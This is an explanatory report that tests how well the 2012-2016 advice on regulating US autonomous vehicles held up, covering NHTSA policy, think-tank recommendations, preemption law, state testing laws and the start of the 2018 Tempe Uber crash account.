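# How well early governance advice for autonomous vehicles held up

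## How the United States regulates cars, and how old advice can be tested

An automated vehicle is a car whose automated driving system does all the driving, at least on some roads or in some conditions. In 2012 such cars were experimental. By 2026 companies were running fleets of them as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, in cities including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

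Between 2012 and 2016, before most of this had happened, think tanks, legal scholars and the US Department of Transportation advised lawmakers on who should license autonomous vehicles, when to set safety standards, whether federal law should override state law, and who should pay for crashes. Enough time has passed to check that advice against events. The comparison is also of some interest beyond cars, because people now give governments similar advice about advanced AI before anyone knows how the technology will turn out.

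Most of the advice proposed changes to a legal system that dates from 1966 and is hard to understand without some knowledge of that system.

### Who regulates what

Roughly, the federal government regulates the car and the states regulate the driver. The federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), a guidance document, lists the agency's jobs. NHTSA sets and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding rules on how new vehicles and their parts, such as brakes and airbags, must perform. It also manages recalls, educates the public and issues nonbinding guidance. The states license drivers, register cars, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles if they choose to, and regulate insurance and liability (who pays for an injury).

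Someone who buys a pickup truck in Ohio and drives it to Texas is subject to both federal and state rules. Federal standards governed the truck's brakes when it left the factory, Ohio issued the plates and the driver's license, and Texas sets the speed limit.

A self-driving car blurs the line between federal and state authority because its software is vehicle equipment, which NHTSA regulates, but also does the job of a driver, whom the states license. In 2016, NHTSA said that its own authority would gradually expand to include something like licensing a non-human driver, while states could treat the software as the driver for purposes such as speed limits. The Department also urged states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government, which became one of the most disputed pieces of advice of the period.

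Cities regulate less, mainly curb space and local streets. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a study for the District of Columbia's transportation department, that some states have barred their cities from regulating automated vehicles directly. They also classify product liability, the branch of injury law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, as a federal matter. That seems to conflict with NHTSA's own list and with the seatbelt and airbag lawsuits described below, in which injured people relied on state law. Product liability is better described as state law that federal law sometimes blocks.

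### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify driving technology using a 0-to-5 scale from SAE International, an engineering body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. The level depends on how the car and the human divide the work of driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
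| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road the whole time | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks | A feature that drives in traffic jams |
| 4 | Drives within set areas or conditions, and gets itself to safety if it cannot go on | Nothing | A robotaxi |
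| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing | None on sale |

The most important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a person must keep watching the road, and such features are usually called driver assistance. From Level 3, the system watches the road, at least for a while. Levels apply to features more than to whole cars because, as NHTSA pointed out in 2016, one vehicle can have separate systems for freeways and for parking.

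As Buckley and colleagues stress, SAE's scale is a set of definitions and contains no method for proving that a system is safe. People often read the levels as grades, with 4 better than 2, but a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

### Self-certification, recalls and exemptions

No federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment*, a section of the U.S. Code (the collected federal statutes), bars anyone from selling a new vehicle that breaks an applicable safety standard or lacks a certificate of compliance. The maker issues this certificate itself, which lawyers call self-certification. The Code requires the maker to fix a permanent label to the vehicle, and bars it from certifying if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was materially false. The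 alternative is pre-market approval, in which a government must approve a product before anyone may sell or use it, as with a new drug.

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, shows how the system works when the maker and the regulator disagree. In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified its purpose-built robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as meeting every federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation, and its inspection report listed multiple apparent violations in December 2024, almost two and a half years after the announcement (Asianet Newsable, 2025). Under pre-market approval, the company and the regulator would have had this dispute before the vehicle could go to market.

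The standards were written for human drivers, and none of them covers how well software must drive. NHTSA was still funding work towards the first such standards in July 2026, according to its announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. An automated car with a conventional design can therefore carry a truthful label that doesn't cover how well it drives. NHTSA acknowledged in 2016 that no specific federal legal barrier prevented the sale of such a car.

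The federal government can instead act once vehicles are on the road. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, NHTSA can have the maker recall it, even when no standard covers the defect. A recall can concern software alone. Zoox recalled its software in 2026 over the way its cars drove in heavy smoke, a hazard no federal standard covers, as Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions.

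The remaining tool is the exemption, by which NHTSA lets a limited number of vehicles onto the road although they do not meet a standard. For example, the federal brake standard requires a brake pedal, and Zoox's car has none because no human will ever drive it. In August 2025, Zoox asked for relief from parts of eight standards, arguing that full compliance would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one (NHTSA's *Zoox*, 2026). NHTSA granted the exemption from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, and attached a condition under which it authorizes Zoox's operations step by step as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). The cap is 2,500 vehicles a year.

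NHTSA runs a separate exemption program for research and demonstrations. From 2016 through 2024 it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, and in 2025 it opened the program to cars built in America.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the robotaxi market, did not need an exemption like Zoox's for its existing fleet because its cars keep the steering wheel and pedals. Oddly, federal law required a long application from Zoox for removing the brake pedal but nothing comparable on how either company's software drives.

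### When federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the rule by which federal law displaces state law. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when state law conflicts with federal law.

The U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* contains the express rule for cars. When a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. If the federal brake standard lets a car take a certain distance to stop, California cannot require a shorter distance for cars sold to the public, though it can for cars it buys for its own use. Where NHTSA has no standard in effect, this clause displaces no state rules, which is why the lack of federal standards for automated driving left the states so much room to regulate.

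Under a second clause that Congress added, a maker that complies with a federal standard can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. Injury suits therefore survive express preemption, but implied preemption may still block them. Two Supreme Court cases about seat restraints show when it does and does not.

In 2000 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked a suit against American Honda over a car with no airbag. A 1984 federal standard let makers choose among several kinds of automatic protection, including airbags and automatic seatbelts. The Department of Transportation had wanted that variety because it feared a public backlash if it forced airbags on everyone, worried that airbags could injure children, and hoped that a mix of devices would show which worked best. A verdict against Honda would in effect have made airbags compulsory.

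The other case, *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), arose from a head-on collision in 2002. Thanh Williamson, who was riding in the rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan with only a lap belt, was killed. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. A later version of the federal standard in the airbag case let carmakers fit either kind of belt in that seat, and the California courts, following the airbag ruling, dismissed the family's suit. The Supreme Court reversed that result without dissent. The Department had left the choice open mainly because it thought shoulder belts in those seats would not be worth their cost. It was not trying to preserve a variety of belts, so the suit did not obstruct its aims.

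In both cases the federal rule gave carmakers a choice that a lawsuit could have taken away. The outcome depended on why regulators had left the choice open, and the Court gave weight to the government's own explanation. So NHTSA could shield makers of automated vehicles from some lawsuits by writing a standard that deliberately protects a range of designs. A standard meant only as a minimum would probably give them very little protection.

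### Testing a recommendation

A recommendation usually joins a prediction to a request, and people who argue about whether it was "right" are often arguing about different halves. It helps to take each one apart with five questions. What forecast does it rest on? What action does it urge? Did anyone take that action? What followed? And did the action bring about what followed, as far as anyone can tell? The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

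- Held up: events showed that the forecast was right or that the action urged was sound.
- Failed: events showed that the forecast was wrong or that the action urged did harm.
- Overtaken: the question that the advice answered stopped mattering.
- Untested: nobody followed the advice, or nobody can trace the outcome to it.

Suppose that in 2014 a think tank advised a state to repaint its highway lane lines, because automated cars would steer by the paint and drift wherever it had worn away. The state repainted in 2016, and by 2020 automated cars there were drifting out of their lanes twice in every 100,000 miles. We couldn't tell from that rate alone whether the advice was right. But in a neighboring state with the same cars, similar weather and worn-out paint, they drifted nine times in every 100,000 miles. Paint is the most likely reason for the difference, so the advice held up.

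If the neighbor's cars had also drifted only twice, the forecast would have been wrong and the advice would have failed. If the neighbor had repainted in the same year, there would be nothing to compare, and better cameras could explain the low figure as easily as paint, so the advice would be untested. If the companies had kept all their cars on city streets, highway paint would have stopped mattering, and events would have overtaken the advice.

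A forecast can come true even though nobody took the action it was meant to support. In that case the forecast held up but the action is untested, and each needs its own verdict. Much of the advice also asked lawmakers to wait. Waiting counts as an action here, but it is awkward to judge because a state that never got round to a bill looks the same as one that took the advice. The verdict therefore depends on whether the state waited and what came of it, regardless of motive.

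### Where the test is weak

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had regulated automated vehicles differently. NHTSA opened its 2016 policy with the 35,092 people who died on US roads in 2015, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that 39,345 died in 2024. This rise is not enough to judge automated-vehicle policy, because robotaxis run in a few cities and road deaths have many causes. Comparing states helps somewhat, since they chose different rules at different times, but companies picked where to operate, and a state with few crashes may simply have few robotaxis.

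Hindsight can distort how we judge old forecasts. In 2016 the Department of Transportation expected to revise its policy within a year and about once a year after that. In July 2026 NHTSA announced that it was updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. A reader in 2016 could not have known about that announcement, which makes the original timetable look naive today. The fairest available remedy is to judge a forecast by what it said and by what a well-informed person could have known when it was published.

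This report tests documents that addressed US lawmakers or regulators, appeared between 2012 and 2016, and made explicit recommendations. These criteria exclude carmakers' promises about launch dates, newspaper predictions, academic models that end without advice, and everything written for other governments. NHTSA's 2016 policy qualifies because part of it advised the states on what to enact, so the report uses it both as a guide to the law and as advice to test.

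A fixed rule makes it harder to select only the advice that turned out well, but it applies only to documents that can still be found. These tend to come from well-known institutions or to be famous for being strikingly right or wrong. Advice such as a consultant's letter that a transportation committee filed in 2013 and never reopened is missing, and there was probably a lot of it. A tally of verdicts is therefore a fair account of prominent advice but a poor estimate of how good ordinary advice was.

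## 2012 to 2016: what advisers told lawmakers

In early 2013, people could read on Wikipedia that self-driving cars were illegal on most public roads. A *New York Times* op-ed writer called them illegal in all 50 states, while reporters credited Nevada, Florida and California with legalizing them. Lawmakers in the other states had reason to wonder whether they needed a statute too. Most of the advice they got over the next few years was to wait, but the advisers disagreed about what lawmakers should put off.

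### Were the cars already legal?

Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at Stanford's law and engineering schools, collected those examples because he thought they were wrong. He had reviewed the relevant law for a study of about 100 pages, released as a working paper in November 2012, and found nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving. In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, a blog post about the study, Smith (2013) pointed out that the three pioneering states had therefore regulated something that was probably already lawful. Nevada required special registration for both the car and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

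The law review version, Smith's *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014), starts from the principle that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Smith therefore looks for a prohibition in three places where one might exist.

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it. The United States is a party to the treaty, which counts as federal law, so states could not override it. Smith thought that a car met the requirement if a human could step in, and that a car with nobody at the wheel probably met it too if it drove as safely and lawfully as a human would.

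Smith found that NHTSA's safety standards, another possible obstacle, generally did not prevent the use of autonomous vehicles, except perhaps for a rule about emergency flashers.

The vehicle codes of the 50 states were harder to reconcile with automated driving, because they were written on the assumption that every car had a licensed human driver. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel, though not to steer with it. The District of Columbia required a driver's full attention. Rules on following distance might prohibit trucks from driving in a tight convoy. States also commonly required "reasonable" or "prudent" driving, and it was unclear how that applied to software whose engineers had made the important decisions long before the car reached the road.

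Smith found no ban on automated vehicles, but he offered draft wording to any state that wanted to settle whether they were legal. He also made five modest recommendations. Regulators and standards bodies should agree on common definitions. The United States should watch efforts to amend a similar treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention, which does not bind it. NHTSA should indicate what it was likely to regulate, and when. States should work out how their codes applied to automated vehicles, including those with no identifiable human operator. Researchers should study the laws on trucks, buses and taxis. On harder questions, such as how to divide responsibility for a crash, he suggested that governments perhaps shouldn't try to give answers yet.

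### Testing only

NHTSA gave the states its first advice on self-driving cars on May 30, 2013, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. It advised them against letting people use the cars for any purpose except testing, and against writing safety standards for the technology. Crowell's *Recent Developments in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2013), a law firm's note to its clients, fairly describes this advice in its subtitle, "NHTSA Turns On the Yellow Light".

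NHTSA based its reasoning on the technology that existed at the time. Its own scale of automation then ended at Level 4, a car that drives itself for a whole trip with or without anyone inside, and the agency knew of no such cars. A few Level 3 cars, which drove themselves in some conditions, were in early testing, and their designs kept changing. NHTSA therefore thought detailed rules were not feasible for the states or the federal government, and that rules written too early might slow improvements in the technology. It also thought self-driving cars had not yet been shown to be safe enough for the public to use.

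It had a good deal to say about how states should handle testing:

- Test drivers should hold a special license or endorsement, which they would get by passing a test and completing a training course or a minimum number of hours in the car.
- A company should certify that its car had already covered a certain number of miles without incident before it went onto public roads, and should submit data from those earlier tests.
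- A licensed driver should sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. NHTSA "strongly" recommended this one.
- Companies should report crashes, near crashes and occasions when the car prompted the driver to take control because the system had failed or could not cope.
- States should consider limiting tests to the roads, traffic and weather that suited the car.

If a state let the public use the cars anyway, the advice was to require at least a specially licensed driver in the driver's seat at all times. That requirement does not suit the robotaxis of 2026, which are designed to run without a driver.

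NHTSA also published a research timetable. By 2017, it hoped to have basic safety requirements for automated systems that it could consider adopting as standards. The agency warned that the schedule depended on funding and that the research had none of its own.

### Four think tanks, 2013 and 2014

In October 2013 the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank in Washington, published *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman 2013), a paper from its competition for graduate students. Fagnant and Kockelman recommended that federal policymakers spend more on research into how autonomous vehicles would affect the transportation system and develop national guidelines for states to use in licensing them. They also recommended that federal policymakers work with the states to set standards for liability, security and data privacy as soon as possible, because uncertainty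 would put off manufacturers and investors.

The licensing proposal had a precedent in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal rulebook for road signs and signals, which states adopt with limited local changes. Fagnant and Kockelman wanted something similar for automated vehicles, so that a manufacturer would not have to satisfy 50 different sets of requirements. They noted that state and federal policy already conflicted. NHTSA had told states not to go beyond testing, while California had ordered its motor vehicle department to write rules for public use by 2015.

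The advisers felt a sense of urgency because the possible benefits were large. Driver error was behind more than 90 percent of crashes, and they assumed that software would remove most of it while adding few errors of its own. If automated vehicles made up a tenth of the fleet and crashed half as often as other cars, they would save about 1,100 lives a year. If they made up nine-tenths and crashed 90 percent less often, they would save 21,700, out of roughly 32,000 road deaths a year at the time. The total benefit, including less congestion and cheaper parking, would be worth about $447 billion a year. These figures depend on the assumed crash reductions, which no one had yet measured on the road.

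In January 2014 RAND, a nonprofit research institute, published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, a book-length guide for policymakers by James Anderson, Nidhi Kalra and four colleagues. It advised states not to legislate yet, because the technology was still changing and premature rules could do more harm than good. RAND had to replace the first version because it contained several errors about state laws, which suggests that even specialists found those laws hard to keep track of.

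RAND also advised lawmakers to allow the cars on the road once they were better than the average human driver, because people die while lawmakers wait for something closer to perfection.

On liability, RAND's concern was that more of the cost of crashes might shift from drivers to manufacturers, who might then hold back cars that would save lives overall. Its authors discussed four possible remedies:

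- Congress could limit injury suits by statute.
- States could adopt no-fault insurance, under which each person's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash.
- The law could presume that the human was always in control, whatever the software was doing, which would keep liability with the driver.
- Courts could weigh the technology's wider benefits when they decided whether a design was defective.

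RAND concluded that the liability problem did not yet justify intervention.

In April 2014 the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, published John Villasenor's *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, which is largely a reply to widespread newspaper warnings that lawsuits would delay or even prevent driverless cars. Villasenor thought that existing product liability law could already handle most of the situations people worried about. If a company accidentally shipped one car with prototype braking software, and a flaw in the software caused a crash, that would be a manufacturing defect, and the company could be liable even if it had taken every possible care. If a car gave its driver too little warning to take over, the injured person would argue that the design was defective, and the company would reply that a longer warning needed very costly sensors for little gain.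 A court would then weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, as courts already did for other products.

Villasenor set out six principles for legislation. Lawmakers should not hold up sales of the cars until liability questions were settled. Courts could be trusted to adapt, as they had with earlier technologies. Congress should not preempt state injury law. States should protect the original manufacturer when someone else converts its car into a self-driving one, because an Illinois court had suggested in 1996 that a manufacturer could be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" modifications, and conversions would soon be foreseeable. The federal government should set safety standards in the long term, but the industry should not have to wait for them. It should also deal with at least part of the liability for commercial trucks and buses, which it already regulated.

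The most permissive advice came in September 2014 from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. In *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars*, Thierer and Hagemann (2014) argued for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking a regulator. Their main arguments were that policy based on hypothetical worst cases would prevent the best cases, that people would adjust to driverless cars as they had gradually adjusted to earlier disruptive technologies, and that the courts would continue to develop remedies for any harm the cars caused. They therefore advised lawmakers to be patient and practice "regulatory forbearance".

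### The federal policy of 2016

By 2016 the federal government had become more optimistic about the technology and more active in regulating it. NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* revised the agency's 2013 statement, judged that widespread deployment was becoming feasible, and promised guidance within six months. The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* followed in September, a little late. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release, *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016), presented the policy as a move from policing cars after sale to checking their safety during development.

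The policy has four parts. In one, NHTSA asked manufacturers to assess their vehicles on 15 points, including where and when the system can drive, how it detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, how well it protects people in a crash, how it resists hackers, and how it handles ethical choices. *Beyond Speculation*, a later Eno report (Lewis, Rogers and Turner, 2017), says NHTSA wanted companies to send in a letter covering these points at least four months before they began testing new automated features on public roads. The agency chose guidance because it was faster than binding rules, and said it might make parts of the policy binding later.

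The Model State Policy, the part for state lawmakers, advised each state to name a lead agency for automated vehicles, require companies to apply for permission before testing, and make them prove they could pay at least $5 million in damages. States would keep their usual powers and leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government. NHTSA said it wanted to avoid "a patchwork of incompatible laws" so that a manufacturer could develop one fleet for the whole country.

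In the part on its existing powers, NHTSA promised to answer simple requests for interpretation of its rules within 60 days and to decide simple exemption requests within six months.

The last part lists powers that NHTSA did not have and that Congress might want to give it. These included:

- making companies show the agency evidence of safety before they sold a vehicle
- approving vehicles before sale, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft
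- ordering a company to stop at once when a vehicle posed an imminent danger
- exempting more vehicles from the safety standards
- regulating software changes after sale.

The Department described the options on this list, including pre-market approval, only as tools that policymakers "may consider". It argued for considering them because the technology was changing so fast that it threatened to outpace the agency's ordinary methods. Citing the 2016 policy as a federal call for pre-market approval therefore overstates what the Department said.

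Lewis and colleagues reported that the industry still objected to the safety letter because it also covered driver assistance systems already on the road and could expose trade secrets, and because states might turn it into a legal requirement. The policy supported the industry on the last point, since NHTSA had written that it did not intend states to codify the performance guidance.

### The advice and the forecasts behind it

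Advice about a technology that barely exists depends heavily on the adviser's forecasts. The table lists each of the main recommendations with the forecast it relies on.

| Question | Recommendation | Forecast behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Smith: work out how existing vehicle codes apply before assuming that the cars need a new law | Existing law will probably allow automated driving |
| Licensing | NHTSA, 2013: allow testing only, with a specially licensed driver in the seat | For now, the cars will need a human who can take over |
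| Licensing | Fagnant and Kockelman: write national guidelines for state licensing | Without them, manufacturers could face 50 sets of requirements |
| Licensing | NHTSA, 2016: name a lead agency, require test permits and $5 million of cover | States will keep regulating, and inconsistent rules will hold back a national fleet |
| Standards | NHTSA, 2013: no state safety standards, and no detailed federal ones yet | Early rules will slow improvement, and research could support basic requirements by about 2017 |
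| Standards | RAND: refrain from state legislation, and allow the cars once they beat the average driver | The technology will change too fast for early rules, and waiting for perfection will cost lives |
| Standards | Thierer and Hagemann: forbear from regulating | People will adapt, and rules aimed at worst cases will block the benefits |
| Standards | NHTSA, 2016: have companies submit a voluntary 15-point safety assessment | The technology will outpace ordinary rulemaking |
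| Preemption | Villasenor: Congress should leave state injury law alone | Any single federal liability rule will contain mistakes, which would then apply everywhere |
| Preemption | NHTSA, 2016: states should leave vehicle performance to the federal government | Conflicting state rules will force companies to build different versions of the same car |
| Liability | Fagnant and Kockelman: set liability standards early | Uncertainty will discourage manufacturers and investors |
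| Liability | RAND: do not intervene yet | Manufacturers' liability may grow, but the problem will not be serious enough in the near term |
| Liability | Villasenor: let courts settle the questions as cases arise | Courts will adapt, as they did with earlier products |

### When the cars would arrive

Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, predicted in September 2012 that Americans could experience self-driving cars within five years. Nissan and Volvo said they would have commercially viable versions by 2020. Fagnant and Kockelman allowed another five years for prices to fall and concluded that the cars might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025.

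Others expected a longer wait. Shortly after California passed its law, the Daily Journal's *Self-Driving Vehicles in California*, an interview with Smith, reported a common view that cars in which the driver could read or nap were at least a decade away. *Autonomous Cars in the Legal Ecosystem* (2015), a law review article, predicted that the first consumer models would arrive in the early 2020s. Villasenor thought fully self-driving cars would not be in widespread use for many years, and cited a forecast by the research firm IHS Automotive of nearly 54 million self-driving cars worldwide by 2035. In 2013, NHTSA gave no launch date and said only that cars would probably change significantly over the next ten to twenty years.

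Expectations rose around 2016. In a Fortune commentary, *This Could Be The Biggest Hurdle For Driverless Cars*, Tillemann and McCormick (2016) expected a consumer-ready car "fairly soon" and considered policy the last major obstacle. One reason was that the price of a lidar, the laser sensor many of the cars use to measure distances, had fallen from about $70,000 to less than $8,000 in a few years.

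The companies' own dates soon began to slip. Lewis and Grossman (2019) compared what companies had predicted in 2016 or 2017 with what they predicted in 2018 in *Beyond Speculation 2.0*, the next Eno report. Tesla had moved from 2017 to 2019, Uber from 2019 to 2021, Volvo from 2020 to 2021 and Fiat Chrysler from 2021 to 2023. Ford still said 2021, and Waymo and Zoox still said 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but Zoox did not get its federal exemption until 2026.

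Most of these forecasts were about cars that households would buy. So was much of the advice, which dealt with special driver's licenses and sticker prices. Fagnant and Kockelman did consider shared vehicles, and cited early simulations in which one shared car replaced nine to thirteen private ones, but they treated sharing as one possible use among several. Fleets made more economic sense than the advisers realized. In 2013 the equipment could add $100,000 or more to the price of a car, which is a lot for a family whose car is parked most of the day. A taxi company can spread that cost over many more trips and also save a driver's wages.

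### Where the advisers disagreed

Nearly everyone agreed that it was too early for detailed technical rules. They disagreed mainly about how freely the cars should be sold and used in the meantime. For example, a car in 2015 might have crashed slightly less often than the average driver but sometimes braked hard for no reason. Under RAND's test, a state should have let families buy it, while under NHTSA's 2013 advice, only the company's test drivers should have used it. Thierer and Hagemann would presumably have let the company sell it without prior approval and left injured people to sue.

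I think the main question is which mistake is worse. If a state allows an unsafe car, people die in crashes that newspapers will report, whereas if it keeps out a safe one, more people die in ordinary crashes that nobody connects to the decision. RAND's test counts both kinds of death, so in principle it is the most attractive of the three. It is much harder to apply, since RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that showing a car was safer than a human driver could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

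The advisers also disagreed about whether the states should follow one set of rules. Fagnant and Kockelman wanted consistency because it would make things easier for manufacturers, as did the Department of Transportation. Villasenor accepted that state courts were sometimes inconsistent but did not think this justified taking away their authority. He was arguing against a 2009 suggestion by RAND researchers that if Congress created a comprehensive federal regime for the cars, it should also consider preempting inconsistent state injury law. Tillemann and McCormick feared that states left to set their own rules would compete to attract companies by regulating as little as possible.

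All of these advisers hedged to some degree. Smith put "probably" in his title, NHTSA called its 2013 advice provisional, and Fagnant and Kockelman wrote that the spread of the cars was "far from guaranteed". RAND warned that many promising technologies never caught on. Thierer and Hagemann quoted that warning but considered it unlikely to apply to autonomous vehicles.

These hedges were reasonable, but they make some of the advice difficult to test. "Not at this time" does not specify when the advice would stop applying. A legislator who read the Mercatus paper in 2018 could not have told from it whether the time for forbearance was over. RAND did name a condition that would end the wait. NHTSA gave a rough date for its research but never tied its advice on public use to that date.

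### How the advisers revised their advice

NHTSA was the first to change its advice. In 2013 it told states to allow only testing. Its 2016 policy covered both testing and deployment, defined as use by members of the public, and no longer advised states to forbid public use. Smith had earlier analyzed state codes, and in *Model State Automated Driving Law* (2017) he drafted a complete statute to fit automated driving into them. RAND's revised 2016 guide kept its main advice, including the warning against premature regulation and the comparison with the average human driver.

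Eno revised its advice the most. By April 2017, 39 states and the District of Columbia had proposed or enacted laws on automated driving, and 13 of those states had enacted them. The patchwork that Fagnant and Kockelman had warned about was forming, and Lewis and colleagues responded by asking for more federal power. The 2013 paper had recommended national guidelines for state licensing, but they wanted Congress to let NHTSA certify automated driving systems. They also wanted Congress to support harmonized state injury laws that tied liability to the certification and to whether the software or the human was responsible for driving, and to limit developers' liability for crashes caused by security breaches. At the same time, they warned governments against making large investments based on hype, and acknowledged that policymakers could learn from the differences between state laws.

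Two years later, Lewis and Grossman were more relaxed about those differences. They still wanted the federal government to regulate the safety of automated driving systems, and still wanted consistent frameworks for developers. But they thought some states would reasonably pass laws or issue executive orders, while others would prefer to do nothing, and that each government had to decide what was right for its residents. Since the cars were still in development, they advised governments to regulate the cars' performance and avoid strict technical requirements.

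## 2011 to 2018: state testing laws and the fatal crash in Tempe

Nevada, Florida and California had all passed laws on self-driving cars before NHTSA urged caution in May 2013, so the advice to wait came too late for them. Among the other states, some wrote rules for testing, many did nothing, and Arizona invited the companies in and imposed few requirements. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and people began to ask whether stricter state rules would have prevented it.

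### The first laws

Nevada's 2011 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to set minimum safety standards and insurance requirements for autonomous vehicles, provide for testing, and confine the tests to specified areas, according to the Nevada Legislature's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013). The department's rules took effect in March 2012. Companies needed a license to test, and some drivers needed an endorsement on their own licenses. Any autonomous vehicle sold in the state needed a certificate of compliance attesting that it met minimum safety requirements. The department would license the certification facilities.

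The certificate brought Nevada close to pre-market approval, but no company was selling a car it could apply to. The legislature then changed its mind, and under the Nevada Legislature's *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2020), the department "may" adopt regulations but cannot add to the statute's requirements. In March 2019 the department repealed part of the testing rules it had written seven years earlier, according to the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Nevada Administrative Code*.

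Florida's 2012 law was much lighter and created no testing license. A company testing on public roads had to keep a person in the car who could take over, and had to show $5 million of insurance or an equivalent.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its testing rules in 2014, under a 2012 law. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the rules for testing with a person on board. It is the crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. To get a permit, a company first had to train its operators and try the car in controlled conditions. The operator had to control the car or actively monitor it. The company could not charge passengers, and had to report crashes and, once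 a year, how often the software or the operator had switched the system off. Most of these rules resembled NHTSA's 2013 advice on testing.

Arizona had no autonomous vehicle statute. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that told state agencies to support testing. The Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a summary of the order, mentions only one substantive duty: a licensed employee, contractor or other authorized person had to monitor and operate the car. The order allowed that person to be outside the vehicle. Companies did not have to apply for anything. A new oversight committee would both advise the transportation department and help advance the technology, two roles that could conflict.

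Thirteen states had enacted laws on autonomous vehicles by April 2017. By June 2019, the NTSB counted 29 states with some policy on automated driving, including Arizona, and 21 with no rules on testing, so the total for 2018 was between 13 and 29. The later count includes executive orders as well as laws.

Most of the state laws relied on a human but otherwise had little in common. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared federal and state documents up to 2018 and found that many states still wanted a person to keep control, often a safety driver, who rides in a test car to take over if it errs. The federal government was moving the other way, and its 2018 guidance no longer assumed that a driver was human.

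### Uber leaves San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. The California DMV ordered it to stop the same day, as Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported. Uber answered that it did not need a permit because its cars required an operator in the driver's seat and so did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. Two days later it refused again, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

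A video of one of the cars running a red light weakened Uber's position. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, and Uber took them off the road. Ducey welcomed the company on Twitter that day, and by the next morning the cars were on trucks to Arizona (KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*).

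The permit that Uber had refused was not hard to get. The DMV said it could issue one within 72 hours of receiving a complete application, and Uber would not have had to report its data from 2016 (The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016)). By contrast, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed "no special permits or licensing required" as part of the state's appeal. This was a clear case of the competition between states that Tillemann and McCormick had feared.

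### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, a few hundred feet from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber test car, a Volvo SUV on its second lap of a fixed route, was coming towards her at about 45 miles an hour, the speed limit. The software was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

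The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table uses data the NTSB took from the car.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
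| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or traveling along the next lane |
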